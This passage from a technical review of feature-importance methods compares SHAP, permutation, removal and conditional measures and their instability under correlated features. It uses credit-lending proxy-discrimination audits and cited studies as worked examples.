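|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Breast tumours | Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
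| Breast tumours | Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Breast tumours | Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Simulated credit | Income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Simulated credit | Income and credit score | 0.98 | 0% |

Highly correlated features have a high flip rate only if they are also about equally important. The researchers found no unstable pairs of features in data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, so it always ranked higher.

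These results cast doubt on the paper's opening example, in which SHAP ranks income first in about half of the retrained credit models and the debt-to-income ratio first in the other half, at correlations of 0.7 to 0.85. In the simulated credit data, the order flipped only 8 percent of the time, even at a correlation of 0.99. It is also unclear how similar two features must be for retraining to reorder them. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the true effects, the flip rate is 48 percent in one of the paper's simulations and zero in another.

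Instability also depends on the measure and the type of model. In the tumour data, 41 percent of all pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91 percent under permutation importance. With neural networks in place of boosted trees, 87 percent were unstable under SHAP. Most of this instability came from the networks themselves. When only the SHAP calculation, which involves random sampling, was repeated on one fixed network, at most 11 percent of pairs were unstable.

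Retraining can also leave the ranking unchanged. XGBoost makes no random choices when it uses every row and column of the data for every tree, so 50 different seeds produced identical rankings. The rankings varied again when the researchers trained each model on a different 80 percent of the rows.

### Models that reach the same decision

An auditor cannot assume that models which make the same decision make it for the same reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) tested this on 24 datasets with four tree-based models and a logistic regression, which is a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The study used only the test cases on which all five models agreed, about 68 percent on average, and compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models on each case, for a total of 93,510 comparisons. It measured similarity by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical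 rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. The average was 0.68 for two tree-based models but only 0.42 for a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

"Agreed" here means that the models predicted the same class, even if their scores differed. With a cut-off of 50 percent, a model that puts an applicant's risk of default at 51 percent agrees with one that puts it at 99 percent. The Shapley values for a prediction add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output, so two models with such different outputs will usually have different Shapley values. The 35.4 percent figure therefore applies to models that reach the same decision, and it would probably be lower for models that gave nearly the same scores.

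Even identical scores would not guarantee identical rankings, because two models could take the same income figure from different credit bureaus.

The disagreements often involved the features that an auditor would look at first. For 200 people in a US census dataset for whom both models predicted the same income bracket, the logistic regression's top features were education, sex and age, while XGBoost's were marital status, relationship and occupation. "Relationship" is a proxy for sex, because its values in this dataset include husband and wife, but an auditor looking for sex discrimination might miss this and object only to the logistic regression's list.

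Thackshanaramana B concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement. There is good reason to expect this, since trees can represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another, and linear models cannot. But the supporting experiment is weaker than it looks. On fixed training data, XGBoost models with different seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of 0.37. The XGBoost models would agree perfectly if XGBoost had made no random choices, in which case the experiment compared each model with a copy of itself. The study also used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the logistic regression, which could account for part of the gap. And model type cannot explain why two neural networks of the same kind disagreed substantially in 34 percent of comparisons, not far below the 40 to 49 percent for models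 of different types.

### Averages and partial rankings

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models independently, 25 for example, and averaging each feature's score across them. If the difference between two averages is no larger than chance would produce, the analyst reports a tie. This gives up completeness to gain stability. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate within groups of correlated features from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. In the simulations in their paper on first-mover bias, retraining with new seeds worked about as well as a more elaborate procedure that selects models for their diversity, although that procedure did better on the tumour data.

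Averaging sometimes requires many models. For perimeter and area, the most unstable pair in the tumour data, the flip rate was still 45 percent with averages of 10 models and 30 percent with averages of 25. It reached zero with averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so only one such group was possible. A tie can also mean that the analyst trained too few models, since more models might reveal a small real difference.

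Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (*Partial Order in Chaos*, 2021) object that an average ranking doesn't show which of its comparisons are reliable. They trained five neural networks on simulated data in which two correlated features, x1 and x2, play exactly the same role. For the prediction they examined, four networks scored x2 higher and one scored x1 higher. The average put x2 first, even though the network that scored x1 higher was the second most accurate. But all five networks ranked both features above the remaining two.

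Laberge and colleagues instead report only the orderings on which every good model agrees, meaning every model whose error is below a chosen limit. This gives a partial ranking, in which some pairs of features have no order. They prove that any ordering in it also holds in the average rankings, so the partial ranking is more cautious. It also covers every good model of a given type, not just those an analyst happened to train. They can compute it for some kinds of model, including linear models and random forests.

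For the lender's three features, we can work out the partial ranking by hand. Suppose the lender considers all linear models and ranks features by the size of their weights. With a noise variance of 1, the orderings that every good model shares are:

| Error allowed above the best model | Shared orderings |
|---|---|
| 2% | X1 above X3, and X3 above X2 |
| 4% | X1 above X2, and X3 above X2 |
| 6% | None |

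The lender can still say that X2 matters least if it tolerates 4 percent more error, but not if it tolerates 6 percent. The method doesn't determine the right limit, so an analyst who reports a partial ranking should also report the limit, and preferably show how the ranking changes with it.

### When the audit is about one deployed model

Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to audits for proxy discrimination. They argue that if a proxy for race and an unobjectionable feature are correlated and about equally important, the finding of a SHAP-based audit is a coin flip, because it depends on the training seed. The obvious objection is that the lender refused people with one particular model, and the claim that this model relied more on postcode than on income is true or false whatever another training run would have produced.

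The objection is right about claims concerning the deployed model, and Caraker and colleagues concede much of it. They accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking, and that a ranking can be faithful to its model even if retraining changes it. Their two auditors who reach opposite conclusions are examining different models, and both may be correct. Averaging across retrained models could mislead here. If half of them use only the ratio and the other half use only income, the two features tie on average, which is false of every model, including the one that refused the applicants.

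Stability also doesn't prove that a score is correct. In the watermark experiment, the attribution methods highlighted the watermark regardless of which photographs the network had trained on, so their stable output revealed little about what each network had learned.

Retraining matters when a claim goes beyond one model. If a lender refits its model every month, a ranking from January may not hold for a refusal in March. If an auditor has no access to the deployed model and trains a replica on the same data, the replica may rank correlated features differently. The claim that the ratio predicts default better than income is about borrowers, so an equally accurate model that relies mainly on income counts against it. A lender might defend a proxy by saying that accurate prediction requires it, but one equally accurate model without the proxy would refute that.

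## Shuffling a feature, and removing it and retraining

An auditor making a claim about a deployed model needs a measure that leaves the model unchanged. Permutation importance does this because it alters only the data, whereas removal importance trains a new model. Correlated features cause problems for both measures. Shuffling one creates borrowers unlike any real ones, and retraining without one lets the new model use a correlated feature in place of the missing one.

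### The shuffling procedure

Permutation importance began as a tool for random forests. Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the cases, so some cases are left over, and these "out-of-bag" cases can serve as test data for that tree. In 2001, Breiman, in *Random Forests*, proposed the following procedure:

1. After growing a tree, shuffle one feature's values among its out-of-bag cases. Leave the other features alone.
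2. Run the altered cases through the tree and record its predictions.
3. After the last tree, let the trees vote on each case, counting only trees that did not train on it.
4. Compare the error rate of these votes with the error rate before shuffling. The percentage increase is the feature's score.
5. Do the same for every other feature.

Many later versions compute the loss of accuracy for each tree and average it over the forest. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler stopped recommending the error rate, which they found too volatile when there are many features. For models other than forests, an auditor can shuffle a column of ordinary test data. This takes little compute, since it requires no training, and it works on any model the auditor can query.

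Shuffling and retraining already disagreed in Breiman's own results. On a diabetes dataset, shuffling ranked feature 2 far ahead of the rest, followed by features 8 and 6. When Breiman trained new forests on selected features, the error rate was 29.7 percent with feature 2 alone, 29.4 percent with features 2 and 8, and 26.4 percent with features 2 and 6. Feature 8 added little because it carries some of the same information as feature 2. Breiman noted that a forest would use two identical features about equally often. Shuffling either would then raise the error by the same amount, even though a model with one of them gains nothing from the other.

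### Borrowers who could not exist

Shuffling a feature is meant to break its link with the outcome, but it also breaks its links with the other features. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men.

Correlated numeric features cause a milder form of the same problem. In the lender's three-feature example, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and only about 0.3 percent of borrowers have values more than 1.34 apart. Shuffling either feature raises that share to 34 percent. The training data contain almost no such borrowers, so the score partly reflects how the model extrapolates.

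How a model guesses depends on its type. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 cases in which the outcome was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x1. But a tree predicts by averaging the training cases that fall in the same box as the new case. For a high x1 and a low x2, the nearest training cases have either two high values or two low ones, and some trees averaged the high cases while others averaged the low ones. Shuffling x2 therefore changed the forests' predictions and gave an irrelevant feature a positive score. Neural networks' predictions varied widely from one trained network to the next in regions without data, and these fluctuations can also inflate a score.

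### Ten features with known weights

To see how much this affects rankings, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome with ten features. Features x1 to x5 had a weight of 1, x6 had a weight of 0, and x7 to x10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten ranged from 0 to 1, and only x1 and x2 could be correlated. They generated 50 datasets of 2,000 cases and computed permutation importance for a forest, a neural network and a linear model.

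With no correlation, all three types of model ranked the features in the order of their weights. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same weight, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The linear models still ranked the features correctly. In a variant where x1 and x2 had weights of only 0.8, more data reduced the problem, but at high correlations the pair still ranked too high with 5,000 cases.

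Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, and the result for forests is more robust than the one for neural networks. Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, generated 1,000 datasets for each setting and found that the forests' scores for x1 and x2 became more inflated as the correlation rose. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also found inflated scores for forests, but their neural networks did about as well as the linear models. Those networks explained about 99 percent of the variance in new data, compared with 85 percent for the forests, so they had probably learned something close to the true formula, which would also hold for unusual combinations of feature values.

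Shuffling can also give misleading scores for linear models. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted three models to a well-known set of Boston house values, and the most accurate was a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Plain shuffling gave its top feature, a measure of residential zoning, a score of about 220, which is an implausible increase in squared error given that the variance of the house values is only 84. When they shuffled the feature in a way that kept its values realistic, the score fell to 0.72. The forest's scores changed much less. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a value outside their range, whereas a product of two features can become very large.

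Whether an inflated score is an error depends on what it is used to claim. It would correctly predict how much worse the model would perform if a data supplier mixed up borrowers' incomes, but it is misleading as a description of how the model treats real applicants.

### Shuffling only among similar cases

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, identified two reasons why forests give correlated features high scores. One is that, during training, a tree chooses its first split by looking at each feature separately, so a feature that merely correlates with an influential one can look almost as good. The forest then uses that feature, so some of the score is deserved. The other is the shuffling itself. A feature's score should be zero if the feature is independent of both the outcome and the other features, but a link with either can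 make the score positive.

Their solution, conditional permutation, shuffles a feature only among similar cases. To score income, the analyst picks the features correlated with it, such as the debt-to-income ratio. A tree's cut-points for those features divide the cases into cells, and the analyst shuffles income within each cell. A borrower with a ratio of 45 percent might then get the income of someone at 47 percent, but not of someone at 15 percent.

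This moves the score towards removal importance. Shuffling income among borrowers with similar ratios changes only the part of income that the ratio cannot predict, which is also the only part a lender loses by dropping income and retraining. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a perfect model and squared error, conditional permutation importance is exactly twice removal importance. In the lender's example, the scores are 0.38 for X1, 0 for X2 and 0.72 for X3, so X3 ranks first. In the ten-feature simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the correct conditional scores are 0.033 for x1 and x2 and 0.044 for x7, which has half their weight. On this measure, x1 and x2 belong near the bottom, although plain shuffling placed them near the top in forests.

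In practice, conditional permutation may remove only part of the overlap between correlated features. Strobl and colleagues simulated twelve features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other. Plain shuffling greatly overrated the correlated features. With conditional permutation, a correlated feature with a weight of 5 scored about the same as an independent one with a weight of −5, which the researchers considered a success because the weights are equal in size. But the other three correlated features predict 87 percent of the correlated feature's variance, so its removal importance is only 3.3, compared with 25 for the independent feature. A fully conditional score would show the same gap. The cells were presumably too coarse to remove all of the overlap.

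The analyst also has to decide which features to hold roughly constant. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) controls this with an adjustable threshold. A strict threshold holds few features constant, so the result is close to plain permutation. A more lenient one holds more of them constant, which moves the result towards what a feature contributes beyond all the others. The paper argues that the right setting depends on the decision, such as whether doctors will use a new medical test alone or alongside an established one. For similar reasons, *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, a letter to the editor, says that a high permutation score for a feature with no effect of its own is "not outright wrong".

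Disagreement about the target also affects how researchers judge these methods. Liang and colleagues tested a relative of conditional permutation that replaces a feature with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but is generated without using the outcome. With linear models, the knockoff scores ranked x1 and x2 correctly when the correlation between features (ρ) was 0.5 or lower, but ranked them too low at higher correlations. They proved that, with two features, a knockoff is uncorrelated with its original only when ρ is at most 0.5. Above that, the correlation between the knockoff and its original is 2ρ − 1, which is 0.8 when ρ is 0.9. They conclude that knockoffs break down when correlations are high.

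That conclusion takes the weights as the truth. We can compare the knockoff scores with exact conditional scores for a feature that has a weight of 1 in a correct linear model and is correlated with one other feature:

| Correlation | Plain permutation | Knockoff | Exact conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.38 |

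The exact conditional score also falls, and slightly further. As measures of what a feature adds to the others, the knockoff scores are close to correct at high correlations and too high at moderate ones.

### Removing a feature and retraining

To measure removal importance, the analyst trains one model on all the features and one more for each feature, with that feature left out, then compares their errors on the same test cases. With 50 features, this takes 51 rounds of training, and more if the analyst averages over random seeds. It also requires the training data and the training program, which a company may be less willing to share than access to the finished model.

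Removing a feature and retraining avoids extrapolation, because the original and retrained models both make predictions only for real cases. Hooker and Mentch compared this method with three alternatives on their ten features: conditional permutation, shuffling a feature and then retraining, and conditional permutation followed by retraining. All four gave similar rankings, with x1 and x2 lower when the two were correlated. The important difference between measures is therefore whether they credit a feature with information that other features also contain, rather than whether they shuffle or remove it.

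The difference also shows up in real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under plain shuffling but low when they retrained the forest on the shuffled data, presumably because features such as the season carry much of the same information. An analyst who used plain shuffling to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which mattered more after retraining.

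In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how accurately different models recover known importance scores. They simulated 48 scenarios 50 times each, combining 200 or 1,000 training cases, 10 or 50 features, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and four kinds of formula. They compared three boosted-tree programs and a penalised linear model with two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. A tabular foundation model has already learned from other data to make predictions from tables. It takes the training cases as part of its input and does not adjust its weights to them, so "retraining" it without a feature just means deleting that feature's column from the input.

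The foundation models usually estimated removal importance most accurately when the formula was complicated. When the outcome depended on products of features, the correlation between estimated and true rankings was 0.73 to 0.75 for the foundation models and 0.65 to 0.71 for boosted trees. Boosted trees did better in one of the hardest scenarios, which had products, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9. They correctly identified 75 percent of the features with positive removal importance, compared with 67 percent for TabPFN-3 and 57 percent for TabICLv2. The comparison may also be unfair to boosted trees, because the researchers chose the trees' settings once, using all the features, and did not adjust them after deleting one. The study did not test plain permutation importance, but it shows that removal rankings can be quite inaccurate with 1,000 cases or fewer, whichever model the analyst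 uses.

Better estimates would still describe the information in the data, as used by newly trained models, rather than what a deployed model does with a feature.

### Missing a proxy

This limitation matters for an auditor looking for proxies. Suppose that X2 is a proxy for race and that the lender has deployed the model 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 + 0.6·X3. Losses actually depend on X1 and X3, as before, so X2 adds nothing once X1 is known. The scores are:

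| Measure | X1 | X2 (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance of the deployed model | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Conditional permutation importance of the deployed model | 0.19 | 0 |
| Removal importance, using the best possible models | 0.19 | 0 |

The deployed model gives the proxy, X2, as much weight as X1, but X2 scores zero on two of the three measures. It scores zero on removal because a model without it can predict just as well. The zero on conditional permutation is more surprising, because that measure is computed on the deployed model. Among borrowers with the same X1, X2 is unrelated to losses, so exchanging their X2 values changes individual predictions without making them less accurate on average. The same would be true of any model, however heavily it relied on X2.

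An auditor can fix this by measuring how much the predictions change instead of how much the error rises. When X2 is conditionally shuffled, the mean squared change in the deployed model's predictions is 0.095. This is evidence, obtained without relying on unrealistic borrowers, that the model uses the proxy.

Removal importance can also miss two proxies that do help predict the outcome, if they are closely correlated. Suppose that average rent and average house price in an applicant's postcode are both proxies for race. They have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and none with the other features, and each has a weight of 0.5 in the best model. Dropping either one and retraining raises the squared error by only 0.005, because the weight on the other rises from 0.5 to 0.995. If the two were identical, both would have a removal importance of zero.

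An auditor who tested one feature at a time might conclude that neither proxy matters. The lender could delete one and announce that it had removed a proxy for race, but the retrained model would give nearly every applicant the same prediction as before.

### Removing features as a group

Dropping both postcode features at once raises the error by 0.995, which shows how much the model gains from them together. This joint score can't be calculated from the single-feature scores. Hooker and Mentch say that removing or shuffling pairs of features together and then retraining is the most reliable check they know of for this problem. But 50 features form 1,225 pairs, so testing them all would take a lot of computation.

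Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest computing removal importance for a growing group of features. The analyst starts with the feature of interest, adds the feature most correlated with it, and continues until the group contains every feature, then plots the scores. In the lender's original example, the score is 0.19 for X1, 1 for X1 and X2, and 1.36 for all three. Adding X2 raises the score by 0.81, although X2's own removal importance is zero, so X1 and X2 must overlap. Adding X3 raises it by 0.36, exactly X3's own score, so X3 does not overlap with the others.

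A group's score doesn't show which of its features the deployed model uses. The auditor also has to decide which features belong in the group. In a proxy audit, the group might include every feature that helps to predict race, but one of those could be income, which a lender has ordinary reasons to use. A high score then wouldn't show whether the model benefits from information about race or about ability to pay.

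Liang and colleagues also mention merging correlated features into one, or keeping only one from each cluster, before training. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but the scores then describe the simplified model. The approach is more useful to a developer who can still choose the features than to someone auditing a model already in use.

### Correcting removal importance for correlation

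Verdinelli and Wasserman have proposed two ways to give a feature its own score without the reduction that correlation causes. The simpler one divides removal importance by the part of the feature's variance that the others cannot predict:

normalised removal importance of Xj = removal importance of Xj / E(Xj − best prediction of Xj from the other features)²

In the lender's example, X1 scores 0.19/0.19 = 1, X2 scores 0/0.19 = 0 and X3 scores 0.36/1 = 0.36. These are the squared weights, which the formula recovers in any linear model. Like the weights, the scores depend on the features' units, so the features need a common scale. In other kinds of model, correlation can still affect the normalised score, though often less than it affects the score before normalising.

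The division also magnifies errors. At a correlation of 0.99, the denominator is about 0.02, so any error in the estimated removal importance becomes 50 times as large. When Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a linear outcome with 21 correlated features, standard forests increasingly underestimated the normalised score as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first and then training a forest on its residuals largely solved this in that example.

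The other correction is the decorrelated score from the three-feature example, which treats the feature as if it were independent of the others. With Z for all the other features,

decorrelated removal importance of X = E₀(f(X, Z) − f₀(Z))²

Here E₀ is an average over every pairing of one borrower's X with another borrower's Z, and f₀(Z) is the average prediction for a given Z over all values of X. (The 2023 paper also divides by the variance of X.) Borgonovo and colleagues equate plain permutation importance with twice this score. That is correct if the features' effects are additive, but not in general. For example, if the outcome is the product of two features with a correlation of 0.9, plus noise, permutation importance is 3.62 but twice the decorrelated score is 2.

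Besides requiring extrapolation, decorrelation makes the estimate more sensitive to ordinary errors in the fitted model. Errors of 0.1 distort ordinary removal importance by roughly 0.1², or 0.01, but can distort the decorrelated score by roughly 0.1. This larger distortion, called first-order bias, can shrink more slowly than the confidence interval as the sample grows, so a narrow interval may miss the true value. The bias can be corrected in theory, but that requires estimating how common each combination of features is, and this estimate is least reliable when features are highly correlated.

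In 2021, Verdinelli and Wasserman tested the method in simulations of four examples, with 10,000 cases each. When they used forests, the confidence intervals for the decorrelated score contained the true value in 75, 0, 21 and 5 percent of simulations. The results were better when they assumed a simple form for the feature's effect, but no method worked well in all four examples. They still favoured some form of decorrelation then, but by 2023 they were calling it "a Faustian bargain" and recommending the normalised score as the simplest and most reliable option.

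None of these versions makes it easy to show that a feature has no importance. The usual confidence intervals for removal importance stop working when the true score is close to zero, and the known remedies all widen the interval. An auditor can therefore report that a score is probably below some small value, but not that it is exactly zero. With two identical features, the corrected scores don't allow even that upper bound, because the normalised version becomes zero divided by zero and the confidence interval for the decorrelated version is infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this appropriate, because no amount of data could separate a feature's importance from that of its exact copy.

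## Shapley values

The Shapley values in the three-feature example divided among the features the variance they explain across all borrowers. Most software instead divides one prediction at a time, and an auditor needs this version to investigate why the lender refused a particular applicant.

### The formula and its axioms

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. For a model, the features are the members. Let v(S) be what the model is worth when only the features in the set S are known, and let d be the number of features. Then

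Shapley value of Xj = sum, over all sets S without Xj, of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and Xj) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in the first brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before Xj, so the formula averages over orders, as in the three-feature example, by summing over the sets S.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

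- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two other worth functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

Linearity is the least obvious requirement. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and dummy. Without linearity, an analyst could give dummy features zero and split the total equally among the other features. That rule satisfies the remaining axioms but is useless for ranking those features.

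The axioms determine how to divide the worth once v is known, but they don't determine v. A credit model needs a value for every input, so someone has to decide what it "predicts" for an applicant whose income is unknown. Sarpong and Commey describe this choice as often the most consequential in the method. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that different choices give very different scores, each the unique solution for its own v. They conclude that the uniqueness theorem does little to justify any particular one.

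### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Both common versions keep the applicant's values for the known features, fill in the missing values from other borrowers, run the model and average the predictions. The marginal version draws the missing values from all borrowers, while the conditional version draws them only from borrowers who match the applicant on the known features.

Take the lender's original model, X1 + 0.6·X3, with its correlation of 0.9 between X1 (the ratio) and the unused X2 (income with its sign reversed). Suppose an applicant has X1 = 1.2, X2 = 1.5 and X3 = 0.5, so that the ratio is high and the income low. The predicted loss is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 above average. X3, the loan length, is independent of the other features and adds 0.3 whenever it becomes known. For the other two, the worth of each set is:

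| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| X2 | 0 | 1.35 |
| X1 and X2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The versions differ only when X2 is known and X1 is not. The marginal version fills in X1 from the whole population, where its average is 0. The conditional version fills it in from borrowers with the same low income, whose average X1 is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

In the marginal version, X1 adds 1.2 in either order and X2 adds nothing. The same reasoning works for any linear model, because learning a feature replaces its average with its actual value, whatever else is known:

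marginal Shapley value of Xj = weight × (the applicant's value − the average value)

A feature with a weight of zero therefore always scores zero.

In the conditional version, X2 adds 1.35 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 0.675. X1 adds 1.2 if it comes first and −0.15 if it comes second, because this applicant's ratio is slightly lower than we would expect from the income. X1 therefore scores 0.525. X2, which the model does not use, ranks above X1, the feature the model relies on most. When scores are compared by absolute value, X2 ranks above X1 for about 36 percent of the borrowers in this population.

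X2 gets credit without violating the dummy axiom because the axiom applies to v. The model's formula doesn't use X2, but adding X2 changes the conditional version of v, so X2 is not a dummy there. Sundararajan and Najmi show that linearity can fail in the same way, so that the scores for the sum of two models differ from the sum of the two models' scores.

### Impossible applicants and missing matches

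Like permutation importance, the marginal version can evaluate the model on impossible combinations of feature values. Suppose a model uses monthly debt payments, income and the ratio of the two. To measure the joint contribution of payments and income, the software keeps an applicant's payments of $2,000 and income of $5,000 but uses another person's ratio, perhaps 15 percent, even though those payments and income make the ratio 40 percent. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example in which one feature is the product of two others. Such combinations don't distort the scores for a linear model, because the formula above holds for any combination of values, but they can distort the scores for forests and neural networks.

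The conditional version avoids impossible cases but is much harder to compute. With d features there are 2^d sets, and each needs an estimate of how the absent features depend on the known ones. Using only exact matches in the data does not work well. If no other borrower shares any of an applicant's values, which is common with continuous features, then learning any one feature identifies the applicant. The first feature in each ordering therefore gets all the credit, and every feature ends up with the same score.

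Sundararajan and Najmi encountered this problem with data on 442 diabetes patients. They fitted a Lasso model that used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave the other seven non-zero scores too. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten scores identical. Treating sufficiently close patients as matches helped, but the scores then depended on whether "close" meant within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

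### What SHAP software computes

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They define SHAP values by the conditional expectation of the model's output given the known features. Because this is hard to calculate, they approximate it by assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal version. Both KernelSHAP, their general-purpose method for any model, and their formula for linear models use this approximation.

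The original TreeSHAP, the SHAP explainer for tree models, filled in absent features using the number of training cases that went down each branch. Kumar and colleagues class this as conditional but note that it cannot credit a feature the trees never use, because the trees contain no information about it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) reports that the SHAP package later switched its tree explainer to the marginal version. Current releases use that version when the analyst supplies a background dataset. Otherwise they use the branch counts.

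Most SHAP scores are marginal by default, even though the original definition is conditional. An auditor who receives a SHAP chart needs to know which explainer and background data produced it. The average in the linear formula, for example, comes from the background data, so the scores change if the lender compares a refused applicant with approved applicants instead of all applicants.

### Which version is right

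Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is correct and that attempts to improve SHAP by respecting correlations are a mistake. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that go into the program. In the world, income may affect the ratio, or something else may affect both, but inside the program the only causal links run from the inputs to the output. Setting one input to a new value leaves the others unchanged, so the analyst should draw the absent inputs from their ordinary distribution and doesn't need to know about causes in the outside world.

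They also tested the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, which is the marginal formula. The marginal scores were close to these contributions, and the conditional scores often were not. The experiment confirms that the software works and that the versions differ, but it couldn't have favoured the conditional one.

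Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the scores should be true to the model or to the data. For the first case, they trained a logistic regression on loans from Lending Club. They ranked each applicant's features by either marginal or conditional scores, then set the features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result too was largely guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in such a model is exactly the change in log-odds from setting it to its average. Still, it shows that an applicant who followed the conditional ranking might waste effort on features that the model ignores.

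Their second experiment was a fairer test because the right answer did not depend on either version. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. After fitting a Lasso model, they ranked the genes by average score. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40 because it gives some credit to genes that Lasso dropped in favour of a correlated one.

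A faster solution was to fit an Elastic Net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties and spreads the weight over correlated genes. Marginal scores for that model did about as well, and fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional version took six hours. An auditor can't switch models as a biologist can, because the audit has to examine the one the lender deployed.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which measures a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effects through other features. Unlike the marginal and conditional versions, it describes what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. For the applicant above, the scores depend on why income and the ratio are correlated. If income affects the ratio and nothing else links them, knowing X2 is worth 1.35 and the scores match the conditional ones. If a third factor causes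 the correlation instead, setting X2 would not change X1, and X2 scores zero, as in the marginal version. The auditor can't determine which is true from the loan data alone.

### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the versions a "catch-22". They reject the marginal one for relying on unrealistic cases, and the conditional one partly because its scores depend on which features the analyst decides to list. Suppose a second credit bureau supplies an exact copy of X2. The lender's model ignores both figures, and its predictions stay the same. Yet the conditional scores for our applicant change:

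| Feature | One income figure | Two identical income figures |
|---|---|---|
| X1 (ratio) | 0.525 | 0.3 |
| X2 (income) | 0.675 | 0.45 each, 0.9 in total |
| X3 (loan length) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With two copies instead of one, at least one is more likely to come before X1 in a random order and receive the credit first. Two auditors examining the same model and applicant could report different scores for the ratio only because one of them counted the second figure as a separate feature.

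Some of their objections apply even when all the features are independent. If a model multiplies its features together and each has an average of zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one value is extreme and the others are ordinary. This happens because no single feature changes the expected output until all the rest are known. A score also doesn't show whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the prediction. In another of their examples, a model with one input predicts 2 − (x − 1)², and x has mean 0 and variance 1. The prediction is highest at x = 1, so raising x further would lower it, but someone with x = 1 gets a score of +2, which might suggest that a higher x would help.

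Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a critical flaw, because each is meaningful in the right setting. This resolves the "catch-22" reasonably well for an auditor who can say which question the score should address, but not the objections about multiplication and direction. Those objections arise because Shapley values compress many comparisons into one number per feature, and they are good reasons not to use a Shapley value as advice to an applicant.

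### When an irrelevant feature ranks first

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a more radical criticism, based on logic, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They look for sets of features that guarantee a prediction, meaning that no change to the other features could alter it. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise.

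One of their examples is equivalent to a lending rule that approves applicants with a job if their income is sufficient, and applicants without a job if their savings are sufficient. All three facts are yes-or-no, independent and equally likely to go either way. Consider an applicant with a job, too little income and sufficient savings. The job and the income are enough to guarantee refusal, so savings are irrelevant to the decision. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the Shapley values are −1/4 for the job, −3/8 for income and +1/8 for savings.

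Savings have a Shapley value above zero because they affect the estimated chance of approval when less is known about the applicant. Half of all applicants are approved, compared with three quarters of those with sufficient savings. The Shapley value averages the effect of savings over this state of knowledge and others, including those in which the job is already known and savings make no difference.

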